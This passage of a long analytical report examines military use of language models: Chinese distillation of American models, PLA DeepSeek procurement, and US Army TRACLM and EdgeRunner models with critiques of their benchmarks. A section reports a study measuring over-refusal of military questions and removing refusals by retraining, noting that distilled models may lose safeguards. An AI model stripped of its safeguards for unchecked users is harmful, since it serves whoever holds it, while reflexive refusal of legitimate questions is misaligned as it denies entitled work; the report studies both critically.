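In all three cases the researchers described the use in their own papers, and they had little reason to invent a dependence on American companies. It is therefore well established that such distillation happens, but much less clear how much of it serves the armed forces, because only the code summariser has a plainly military purpose.

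No American model is named in the examples that sound most like weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology distilled an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and support targeting decisions after losing its radio link. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar to recognise targets in a simulated operation at sea. Shrinking a model to run on small hardware is routine, and the original models may well have been Chinese. Cheung also finds that most of the surveillance work involved distilling Chinese models. The 80 documents are evidence of wide interest in distillation, but only some concern distilling American models.

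Cheung makes the stronger claim that PLA scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, the most expensive part to develop. The Xidian project fits this claim, but the other two don't fit it well. Summarising code and sorting posts take little reasoning, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were not their makers' best models even when the researchers used them. Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish one to two years after the work is done, so current projects may be more ambitious, but the delay isn't evidence that they are. Several of Cheung's footnotes, including the one for the Claude case, seem to belong to other papers, which makes the article's claims harder to check.

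OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic said it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. China's government had already rejected American complaints about distillation. It accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American firms also use distillation. The PLA also worries about copying, and in January 2026 researchers at its Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its public answers.

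### What keeping the weights closed prevents

Access controls on closed models protect the weights, but customers still receive text, and anyone who has that text can train another model on it. After ChatBIT, many commentators nevertheless treated closed models as the safe alternative. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, contrasts open models with closed ones that "operate under strict access controls".

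In 2023, Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public website. They had no access to OpenAI's weights and didn't need to query ChatGPT themselves. The computing cost about $300.

Keeping the weights closed limits what a military can take. Unit 96941 got a model that summarises code, but with the weights of GPT-3.5 it could have run the whole model on classified code and retrained it for other jobs. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation is best understood as "transferring selected capabilities" into a cheaper system under local control.

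A closed developer can also notice misuse and cut off the account, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). This shows that a developer can detect very large-scale copying, though perhaps only after much of it has happened. A project the size of Vicuna, which used 70,000 conversations, would be far harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

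Chinese military teams have less and less need to distill American models. Chinese developers now publish models much stronger than GPT-3.5, and a team can use one of those as the teacher, as SALUTE's developers did with Qwen3-30B. Cheung describes distilling Western models as important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

The PLA may also benefit from closed American models indirectly, by using Chinese models trained on their outputs. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reviews PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, and notes that some of these models were reportedly distilled from American ones. Part of the evidence comes from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as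 its creator. This is suggestive at best, because the models could have picked up those names from the large amount of ChatGPT and Claude text on the web.

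## DeepSeek in Chinese military and police purchasing

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese military researchers and their suppliers worked with both foreign and domestic models. In February 2025, the PLA began asking suppliers for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by name. Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, which the PLA posts on a public website.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

The move to domestic models started before DeepSeek became famous. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the change at DataExa, a Xiamen software firm that lists PLA theatre commands among its customers. In October 2023 DataExa said it had built its military model, Tianji, on a platform that combined the foreign models Llama, from Meta, and BLOOM, from an international research group, with the Chinese model ChatGLM, from Tsinghua University and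 the start-up Zhipu. By September 2024 the firm had applied for a patent on fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for military use.

But foreign models remained in use. In October 2024 the PLA's National University of Defence Technology applied for a patent on processing satellite images with two small Llama models. The same month, a research academy of the arms maker Norinco proposed fine-tuning a ChatGLM-based model on spies' reports, intercepted signals and other intelligence.

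Patent applications sometimes name models that the applicant hasn't used. One application from the Academy of Military Sciences mentions Claude, GPT-4, Gopher and Chinchilla. Google DeepMind never released the last two, so the applicants can't have run them. They probably listed every model they knew of to make the patent cover as much as possible.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Haver found the first procurement document naming DeepSeek in February and most of the others between March and May. By late May, DeepSeek appeared significantly more often than ChatGLM or Qwen.

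### How many notices name DeepSeek

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen. Sunny Cheung, who had earlier written about ChatBIT, reviewed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, released the same week, reports that "dozens" of them requested DeepSeek-based tools.

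In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests. They selected the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. The requests date from 2023 and 2024, so the collection ends just before the PLA began naming DeepSeek.

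| Survey | Documents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Haver, June 2025 | Military and defence-industry purchasing records | Over 150 references to DeepSeek, some to the same document |
| Reuters, October 2025 | Hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records | 12 tenders indicating DeepSeek, 1 mentioning Qwen |
| Jamestown Foundation, October 2025 | Several hundred PLA tenders from six months | "Dozens" asking for DeepSeek-based tools |
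| Probasco and colleagues, February 2026 | Over 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023–2024 | None by model or technique |

Dozens of notices is a small number for an organisation of the PLA's size. Its platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, though presumably few of them involve AI. The CSET collection is a fairer comparison, with about 2,250 AI-related requests every six months. If the PLA continued at that rate in 2025, fifty DeepSeek notices would be about 2% of its AI-related requests. The share among language-model purchases must be much higher, because CSET also counted autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and factory robots.

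Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for small sums and gave suppliers three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers conclude that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, and this seems true of the DeepSeek notices too.

There are examples from 2026 but no comparable count. In November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on Chinese models. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found a January notice for command-system servers that had to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A May document asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents using DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all of which had to work offline. These buyers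 seem less committed to DeepSeek than those of 2025 and more interested in having a choice of several Chinese models.

### A cyber range in Anhui

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", a cyber range, or closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, reports that the system had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

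Penetration means breaking into a system. A language model can help by reading the results of a network scan, suggesting which weakness to try and writing the next command. On a range, it could advise a trainee or play the attacker against trainees who are defending. The unit would learn something from either use about using the model against real targets, but the notice is for a training system.

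This case reaches only the third step on the scale of evidence, a tender. No public account reports a price, a winning bidder or a delivery. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Even the date is uncertain, because the committees describe a cyber-range notice of 10 July with the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The unit may have advertised the project again, another unit may have copied the specification, or one of the dates may be wrong. An analyst who added the two accounts might count one project twice.

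### Hospitals and office work

The best evidence of actual use comes from hospitals. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, reports that military hospitals had used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors by March 2025. The information came from the PLA's Central Theatre Command through the *South China Morning Post*. This evidence ranks near the top of the scale, although the brief doesn't identify the doctors or say how often they followed the suggestions.

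A later notice, dated 2 July, suggests that demand continued. According to IANS, it called for DeepSeek or Qwen to run on local machines to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. Drafting records is a sensible first use for a language model because a doctor can check the text before signing it.

In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, the PLA requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network where staff could adapt them. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, extracting key information, answering questions, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. DeepSeek's main models at that time handled only text, so they could do the first four tasks, but comparing images would require other software, and analysing flight paths probably would too. A "DeepSeek system" may therefore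 include other software besides DeepSeek's models.

Public records rarely show how a purchase ended. Haver found one partial exception, a November 2024 tender for a generative AI system to spot signs of infectious disease in online data. The PLA's disease-control centre very likely supervised the project. The Beijing company Zhongke Wenge ranked first among the bidders in results published a month later. The top bidder usually gets the contract, but the ranking doesn't show that the company delivered a working system. The tender also predates the wave of DeepSeek notices.

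### Police pilots

Police forces have tried DeepSeek for similar paperwork. The Jamestown Foundation describes pilots in which the model compiles case data, writes incident reports and advises officers on the street. An officer at a traffic accident might dictate what happened and get back a draft report with the relevant regulation. The evidence consists of articles in Chinese policing and security journals, and they include no named supplier, no price and no police force that has put the system into regular service. This evidence therefore belongs at the bottom of the scale, with research papers, even though the articles describe pilots already under way.

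According to the same account, DeepSeek analyses faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video. V3 and R1 couldn't do this by themselves, because they don't accept images. Ordinary recognition software probably analyses the video and passes its results as text to DeepSeek, which summarises or searches them. China's police had such software long before DeepSeek existed, so DeepSeek may add less to surveillance than described.

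The Jamestown Foundation also writes that most of these applications are still pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. This is plausible, but the foundation cites *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book by the political scientist Minxin Pei, published before DeepSeek's models spread through the Chinese government.

### Vehicles, drones and battle planning

In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can autonomously carry out combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered it and that Communist Party officials promoted it as an early sign of China's progress in military AI. Norinco did not answer questions about it.

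DeepSeek probably doesn't steer the P60. At 50 kilometres an hour the vehicle travels about 14 metres every second, and R1 can take many seconds to answer. The model would be better suited to turning a spoken order into a list of tasks or choosing between routes, while faster software handles the driving. Norinco had only weeks between R1's release and the unveiling, or at most about two months if it used V3. That was enough time to connect a language model to a nearly finished vehicle, but not to design the vehicle around one. The P60 is better evidence than a patent because the vehicle exists, but no public record shows that the PLA ordered it.

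Drone projects are mostly at an earlier stage. Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 on using DeepSeek to help a swarm of drones decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets such as other drones. The PLA issued a tender for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Neither document shows that anyone built the system it describes.

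Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, each with different terrain and forces. No staff could plan properly at that speed, so the 48-hour figure is almost certainly not a measurement. Reuters could not verify the claim.

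Chinese military writers also disagree about what DeepSeek can do. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a study on drone combat describes DeepSeek as about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough to run on a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes of memory even at eight bits per weight, far more than a small drone could carry. The drone would need one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

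Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy are more sceptical. They consider R1 too large for small unmanned platforms and warn that V3, which they call more compact, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. V3 is actually the same size as R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, but unstable targeting advice would be a serious problem from a model of any size. Defence institutes also report uneven response times and tests with too few samples to support firm conclusions.

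### Why buyers ask for DeepSeek

The simplest reason DeepSeek appears in these purchases is that its weights are free. A contractor can download the model, install it for a military customer and charge only for hardware and labour. The hardware may be expensive. At eight bits per weight, the full R1 needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights alone, and conversations take up additional memory.

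Much of the money therefore probably goes to companies that sell servers. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, with one of the biggest going to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology. The firm has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan (ten million is about $1.4 million), and its customers include the PLA and the state aerospace company CASC. These are the most definite purchases in the record, at the fourth step on the scale, but a contract for servers doesn't show how soldiers use the model.

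Local installation matters as well. The GLM, medical and May 2026 projects all required models on the buyer's own machines or networks.

Buyers also want domestic technology. 100 Trust is part of a national programme to replace foreign computer products, and its machines mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over important digital systems. An American model such as Llama would fit this policy badly even if it performed better.

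Fashion and politics are probably part of the reason the 2025 tenders named DeepSeek rather than Qwen, which is also Chinese and has downloadable weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025, the month of the first notice, and state media promoted the company heavily. DeepSeek was a safe choice for purchasing officers, and suppliers had good reason to name it in their brochures.

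According to its annual report, the Chinese data company TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as the basis for its Tuotian model in April 2024, nine months before R1 came out. TRS lists "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities as customers for a version that searches and analyses public information. Haver relies on this claim to judge that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

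### Huawei and Nvidia chips

The preference for domestic equipment has not ended demand for Nvidia chips. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in September 2022. Reuters nevertheless found that the National University of Defence Technology and seven other universities with a history of defence research had filed 35 patent applications mentioning A100s over about two years, compared with 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not determine whether the A100s had reached China before the ban. Patents describe equipment that a laboratory already had, so these figures are better evidence of past purchases than of current ones.

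Procurement requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants now. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although many notices in its collection require domestic technology. In July 2024 one unit tried to rent ten million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

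In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". The work concerned electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which can predict how an object looks to radar and heat sensors. Two H100s can hold a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Retraining every weight of such a model with the usual method takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so the laboratory may have planned to adapt the model as well as run it.

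"DeepSeek-70B" almost certainly refers to a model that DeepSeek produced by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was asking to run a modified American model on American chips.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military needs. A few old chips are enough to adapt a published model, but not to train a leading one from scratch. The SALUTE team's final training run took only 166 chip-hours, though on a newer Nvidia chip.

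CSET's researchers argue that limits on chip exports would still slow the PLA, because it relies on models that civilian laboratories trained on American-designed chips. This argument is reasonable for future models, but export limits can't affect the versions of DeepSeek and Qwen that military units already hold.

### What the notices leave out

Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung had collected. Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual requests, partly because the documents are no longer online. The House committees put some of their material in a classified annex.

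The public notices are also unrepresentative. The PLA publishes them especially to attract companies that have not worked for it before, so they probably overstate the role of small private firms and short experiments. Classified projects and work given directly to established arms makers may never appear in them.

Several accounts of the PLA's use of DeepSeek rely on the same evidence. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter about Nvidia that DeepSeek was "now integrated into" PLA systems. SpaceDaily reported that the letter cited the Jamestown Foundation's study, which relies largely on procurement documents. Those documents show that units asked for DeepSeek and that companies won some contracts, but not how far the PLA has got in using it.

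A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't establish this, since a contractor can install the published weights without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The clearest public claim of contact between a developer and a military unit concerns Zhipu. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had repeatedly visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

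DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters' questions about military use, and Huawei declined to comment. Beijing objected in October 2026 after the United States barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek. *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the order also covered other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. According to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, the foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, and the commerce ministry promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Both statements were about trade and technology policy rather than the PLA's use of DeepSeek.

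## TRACLM and EdgeRunner: small models tuned for American soldiers

The US Army began adapting open-weight models at about the same time as the Chinese teams. Its first such project, TRACLM, came from a small office of military analysts and never went beyond research. EdgeRunner 20B is a later model from a private company, which claims the model equals one of the strongest closed models on military questions while running on a laptop.

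### Why the Army tuned its own models

In October 2022 The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), an Army office, was helping to evaluate Project Convergence, a large experiment that tests whether new equipment works together. Its analysts had to get through each day's reports on classified networks, and they used T0, a published model with three billion weights, to summarise documents and sort them by topic. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but struggled with Army jargon and descriptions of equipment. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and the analysts could not have used a commercial service in a classified setting anyway.

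TRAC then trained three versions of its own model on chips at the Naval Postgraduate School. The team collected the training text from the Army's publications website, which provided more than 4,300 unclassified documents with about 82 million tokens.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | RedPajama, 3 billion weights | Llama 2, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
| Training material | Raw Army text | Raw Army text, then 52,000 general question-and-answer pairs | 500,000 Army pairs mixed with 300,000 general ones |
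| Training time | 18 hours on 16 chips | 8 hours on 8 chips | 26 hours on 4 chips |
| Score on Army exam questions, % | 31.5 | 57.7 | 69.9 |

For version 1, the team did little more than lowercase the text and tidy the spaces, assuming the base model would cope. The resulting model could continue a passage of doctrine but couldn't reliably follow an instruction. Version 2 followed instructions better but struggled with follow-up questions. Ruiz and Sell suspected that its training set of 52,000 pairs was too small, and that the lack of any Army material in it mattered more.

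For version 3 of TRACLM, the team had Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, turn the manuals into questions and answers. Mixtral wrote and graded each pair, and the program skipped a passage after ten failed attempts. The team left out continued pretraining this time, though SALUTE's developers later kept that step.

The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v2-7b-base* lists Meta's Llama 2 licence for TRACLM version 2. The US Army was therefore arguably breaking much the same ban on military use as the developers of ChatBIT.

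### How MilBench worked and what it showed

Ruiz and Sell judged the first two versions by reading their answers to a fixed set of prompts. They then built MilBench, a collection of five multiple-choice tests with software to run them. Four of the tests have 10,000 items each, adapted from an older collection of military text. In one of these, the model has to fill in a missing word. In the others, it has to decide whether one sentence follows another, whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

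The fifth test, the only one that resembles a soldier's exam, has 577 questions from military science courses at West Point and from the Army's staff college. The staff-college questions came from online study guides, so the base models' original training data may have included some of them, with the answers.

MilBench takes the model's five most probable next tokens, drops any that are not permitted answers, and counts the most probable one left as the model's answer. If a model gives "The" 40%, "B" 25% and "A" 10%, its answer is B. This method is quick, but a model that tends to start with a phrase may have no permitted answer among its top five.

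| Model | Army exam questions, % | General knowledge, % | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM version 3 | 69.9 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ready-made | 60.8 | 52.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ready-made | 72.9 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, ready-made | 70.3 | 68.1 | 66.0 |

The average covers the five Army tests and two public tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. TRACLM has the best average, but Llama 3, an ordinary model of similar size, got 17 more exam questions right, a gap small enough that it could be chance. Still, an Army office that had waited for Meta's next release would have got about the same exam score without training a model.

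TRACLM's lead comes mostly from the tests of sentences and paragraphs. Three of these are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. Mixtral scored 44% on paraphrases, so it probably had trouble with the format and not just with Army vocabulary.

The three versions also had different base models, so the rise from 31.5% to 69.9% can't all be due to better training data. The ready-made Mistral 7B is a fairer comparison because it has the same base as version 3. Version 3 scored nine points higher than Mistral on both the exam questions and general knowledge. Army manuals would hardly improve general knowledge, so some of the gain on the exam questions probably came from the 300,000 general pairs or from practice at answering questions.

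The Army text made a visible difference in some answers. When the team asked which principle of supply mattered most as a brigade advanced, TRACLM correctly described Class III as fuel and Class V as ammunition. Zephyr, another model built on Mistral 7B, described them as consumables and repair parts.

### What became of TRACLM

No public record shows TRACLM in regular service. Ruiz and Sell call it academic research and advise "extreme caution" before anyone builds it into an Army system. Version 3 could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 words, and made up more information as it approached that limit. Like some Chinese models, it sometimes identified itself as an OpenAI product. TRACLM did so because the general training pairs included such statements.

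For version 4 the Army switched to a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, according to *traclm-v4-7b-instruct* from the Transformation Decision Analysis Center (TDAC). TDAC replaced TRAC and another analysis office on 4 February 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Activates Transformation Decision Analysis Center*. Version 5 uses OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and is the first version the team trained to call other software. The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v5-13b-instruct* repeats the warning to use extreme caution.

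In May 2026 TDAC, an American military office, listed only version 4 on its Hugging Face page, so it was still offering a model built on Alibaba's weights.

### EdgeRunner 20B

In October 2025 EdgeRunner AI described EdgeRunner 20B, its version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Three models produced the 1.6 million training records. The first summarised each military document, the second wrote questions and answers about each part of the document using the summary as context, and the third approved, corrected or discarded each pair. EdgeRunner AI trained the final model on the records in ten passes.

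In two training runs that differed only in learning rate, the model trained at the rate ten times higher made twice as many errors on the largest military test. Adding model-written reasoning to the training data also made the results worse. With the settings FitzGerald and colleagues chose, the model lost little general ability. They compared it with gpt-oss-20b on six public tests at three levels of reasoning effort and found a statistically significant decline in only one of the eighteen comparisons, school arithmetic at low effort.

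The team wrote four military tests with open-ended questions, and another model graded the answers. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber test from scratch. The team used models to help prepare the other three tests, which Army officers checked.

FitzGerald and colleagues publish only relative errors, not scores. The table compares EdgeRunner 20B's errors with those of GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, at the same level of effort. A minus sign means EdgeRunner 20B made fewer errors.

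| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | −5%, tie | −27%, tie | −35%, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8%, tie | +32%, tie | +69%, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | +24%, tie | +39%, tie | −9%, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | +5%, loss | −5%, win | −5%, win |

That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties.

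### Whether this amounts to parity

FitzGerald and colleagues write that their model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in all but the two losses. A significance test can support "exceeds", but a tie means only that it found no clear difference, and a short benchmark can miss even a large one. To show that the models match, the team would have had to decide beforehand what gap is too small to matter, then show that the true gap is almost certainly no larger.

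On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points. Doubling the standard error gives a 95% range from about 70% fewer errors to about 150% more. The scores are secret, but the size of the margins implies that GPT-5 got about 6 to 11 of the 142 questions wrong. If so, EdgeRunner 20B made two to four more mistakes, far too few to show which model is better.

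The results counted as ties include gaps in both directions. For example, EdgeRunner 20B made 27% fewer errors on combat arms at medium effort.

The claim holds up best for general military knowledge. That test has 5,000 questions, enough to detect small differences, and the two models stayed within about 5% of each other at every level of effort. The claim holds up worst on the combat medic test, where GPT-5 scored clearly higher at high effort and had a lead at medium effort that was close to significant. Errors matter more in combat medicine than in most other fields, so an army with access to GPT-5 would probably want its medics to use it.

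The tests may also favour EdgeRunner 20B. Models prepared three of the tests using a version of the process that produced EdgeRunner 20B's training data, though the team used different instructions and removed near-identical questions. On the cyber test, the only one a person wrote without AI, EdgeRunner 20B did not win at any level of effort. The published comparison with GPT-5 leaves out the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't tell how much the 1.6 million training records helped.

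EdgeRunner AI sells the product and wrote the tests, which it keeps private for national security reasons, though it offers to let American service members and civil servants audit them. Ruiz and Sell also keep their questions private, since anyone who had them could train a model on the answers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but an independent body could still hold and run the tests.

### The case for models that run without a network

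A small model can be useful to a soldier who has no access to GPT-5, even if it is less capable. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* quotes a participant as saying that storage and computing are almost unlimited at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

FitzGerald and colleagues also argue that local models save money. They estimate that, at GPT-5's 2025 prices, a user who asks 25 questions each working day would cost $249 a year, or about $250 million for a million users. If each request triggered 15 calls to the model, as with software that carries out whole tasks, the annual cost per user would rise to $6,273. A local model has no charge per question. But they assume that users already have suitable laptops, and many soldiers presumably don't.

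The model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it slow on the MacBook Air, where it generates 23 tokens a second. FitzGerald and colleagues assume an average of 2,625 tokens per question, including the reasoning. At that length, the mechanic with the overheating transmission would wait nearly two minutes for a complete answer on the Air, compared with about 28 seconds on the researchers' MacBook Pro.

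Someone also has to carry each update to the air-gapped machines. EdgeRunner AI releases a new version of its software every quarter, according to Intel, whose chips it supports.

### Refusals as a reason for wanting the weights

A soldier may have a good reason to ask how a militant group builds its bombs. Developers train their models to refuse many such questions because most users are civilians. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (March 2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues measured how often models refuse them. Army veterans, led by one with twenty years in the special forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe. The team put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

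| Model | Answered, % | Refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (closed) | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 38.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B (open) | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT 5.2 (closed) | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano (closed) | 1.5 | 97.3 |

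In the remaining responses, the models evaded the question, claimed not to know the answer or returned nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions, probably because a separate filter blocked them. A developer could switch off such a filter for a military customer more easily than retrain the model.

EdgeRunner 20B answered no more of these questions than the OpenAI model the company built it on. Training on 1.6 million military records had taught it military facts but had not made it refuse fewer questions. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a Mistral model, answered 63.7%.

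Open-weight models appear at both ends of the table, so publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself mean fewer refusals. The advantage is that militaries can retrain these models without asking the developer, as the Pentagon had to when it wanted few refusals from OpenAI's models. FitzGerald and colleagues found that they could remove most refusals with little loss in the model's other abilities, but removing nearly all of them caused a much larger loss.

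The veterans chose questions that they expected to cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often a model refuses ordinary military questions. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate of the 31 models, at 98%. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) applies that figure to well-known models in general, reporting that they reject commands from military commanders "some 98 percent of the time".

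The answer rates don't measure accuracy either. The software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matches to a second model for judgement. A response without such a phrase would count as an answer even if it was wrong or left out the crucial part.

FitzGerald and colleagues would keep some refusals, removing only those that get in the way of a mission. They list harassment, sexual material, deception, impersonation and the exposure of personal information among the behaviours that developers commonly train models to avoid, and write that many of these safeguards "can and should be preserved in military models". This seems to conflict with their call elsewhere in the paper for "zero refusals", unless they mean only refusals of legitimate military questions.

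A laptop can also be lost or stolen, and a model that explains explosives to a combat engineer will explain them to whoever has the laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore recommend strong security even for models trained only on public documents. The model should also refuse some requests for legal reasons. A soldier might ask how to make a prisoner talk, for example, and some versions of that question should be refused. Refusal is a crude safeguard because the model can't check who is asking or why, but on a machine with no network it may be the only one available at that moment.

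### Evidence of fielding

EdgeRunner AI has military customers, but there is little public information about how they use its software. In September 2025 it offered military users free trial access (EdgeRunner AI, *EdgeRunner Announces New Military Agents in Public Beta*, 2025). By April 2026, according to Defense One, the company had contracts and research agreements with Special Operations Command and the Army's special warfare school. It was also working with the Navy to put its software on warships and submarines, and with Lockheed Martin on the Army's next command system.

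The Space Force signed a six-month, fixed-price contract with EdgeRunner AI. The company's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* says the aim is to speed up purchasing, so the users will be officials at desks with a network connection. In June 2026, Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* reported that the company's software had gained access to secret American military data. If that means formal clearance, the software reaches the fifth step on the scale of evidence, an approved system.

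None of this shows that soldiers use EdgeRunner 20B. The company announced it as a "research model", and its platform can run other models.

The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, left a much larger record of use. Its developers at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center didn't train any models. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* cites Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, as saying that CamoGPT hosted published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. Doyle wanted an Army-specific model because it would handle acronyms and doctrine better.

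EdgeRunner AI and Doyle's centre announced such a model, EdgeRunner-Camo, on 18 August 2026. To prepare it, they analysed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026). They filtered out personal details, questions unrelated to the military and questions that needed outside tools. The data therefore reflects what soldiers ask, whereas TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B learned from questions that other models generated.

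The company reports up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests, in a statement published by Intelligence Community News as *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The 37% figure is the best result, and the partners wrote these tests too. Deployment of the model was still only planned at the time of the announcement.

Most American military users of language models use tools other than TRACLM and EdgeRunner. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which began with Google's closed Gemini, had 1.7 million users by September 2026, more than half of the department's workforce. EdgeRunner AI has not published a comparable figure.

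## The Pentagon's choice between open and closed models

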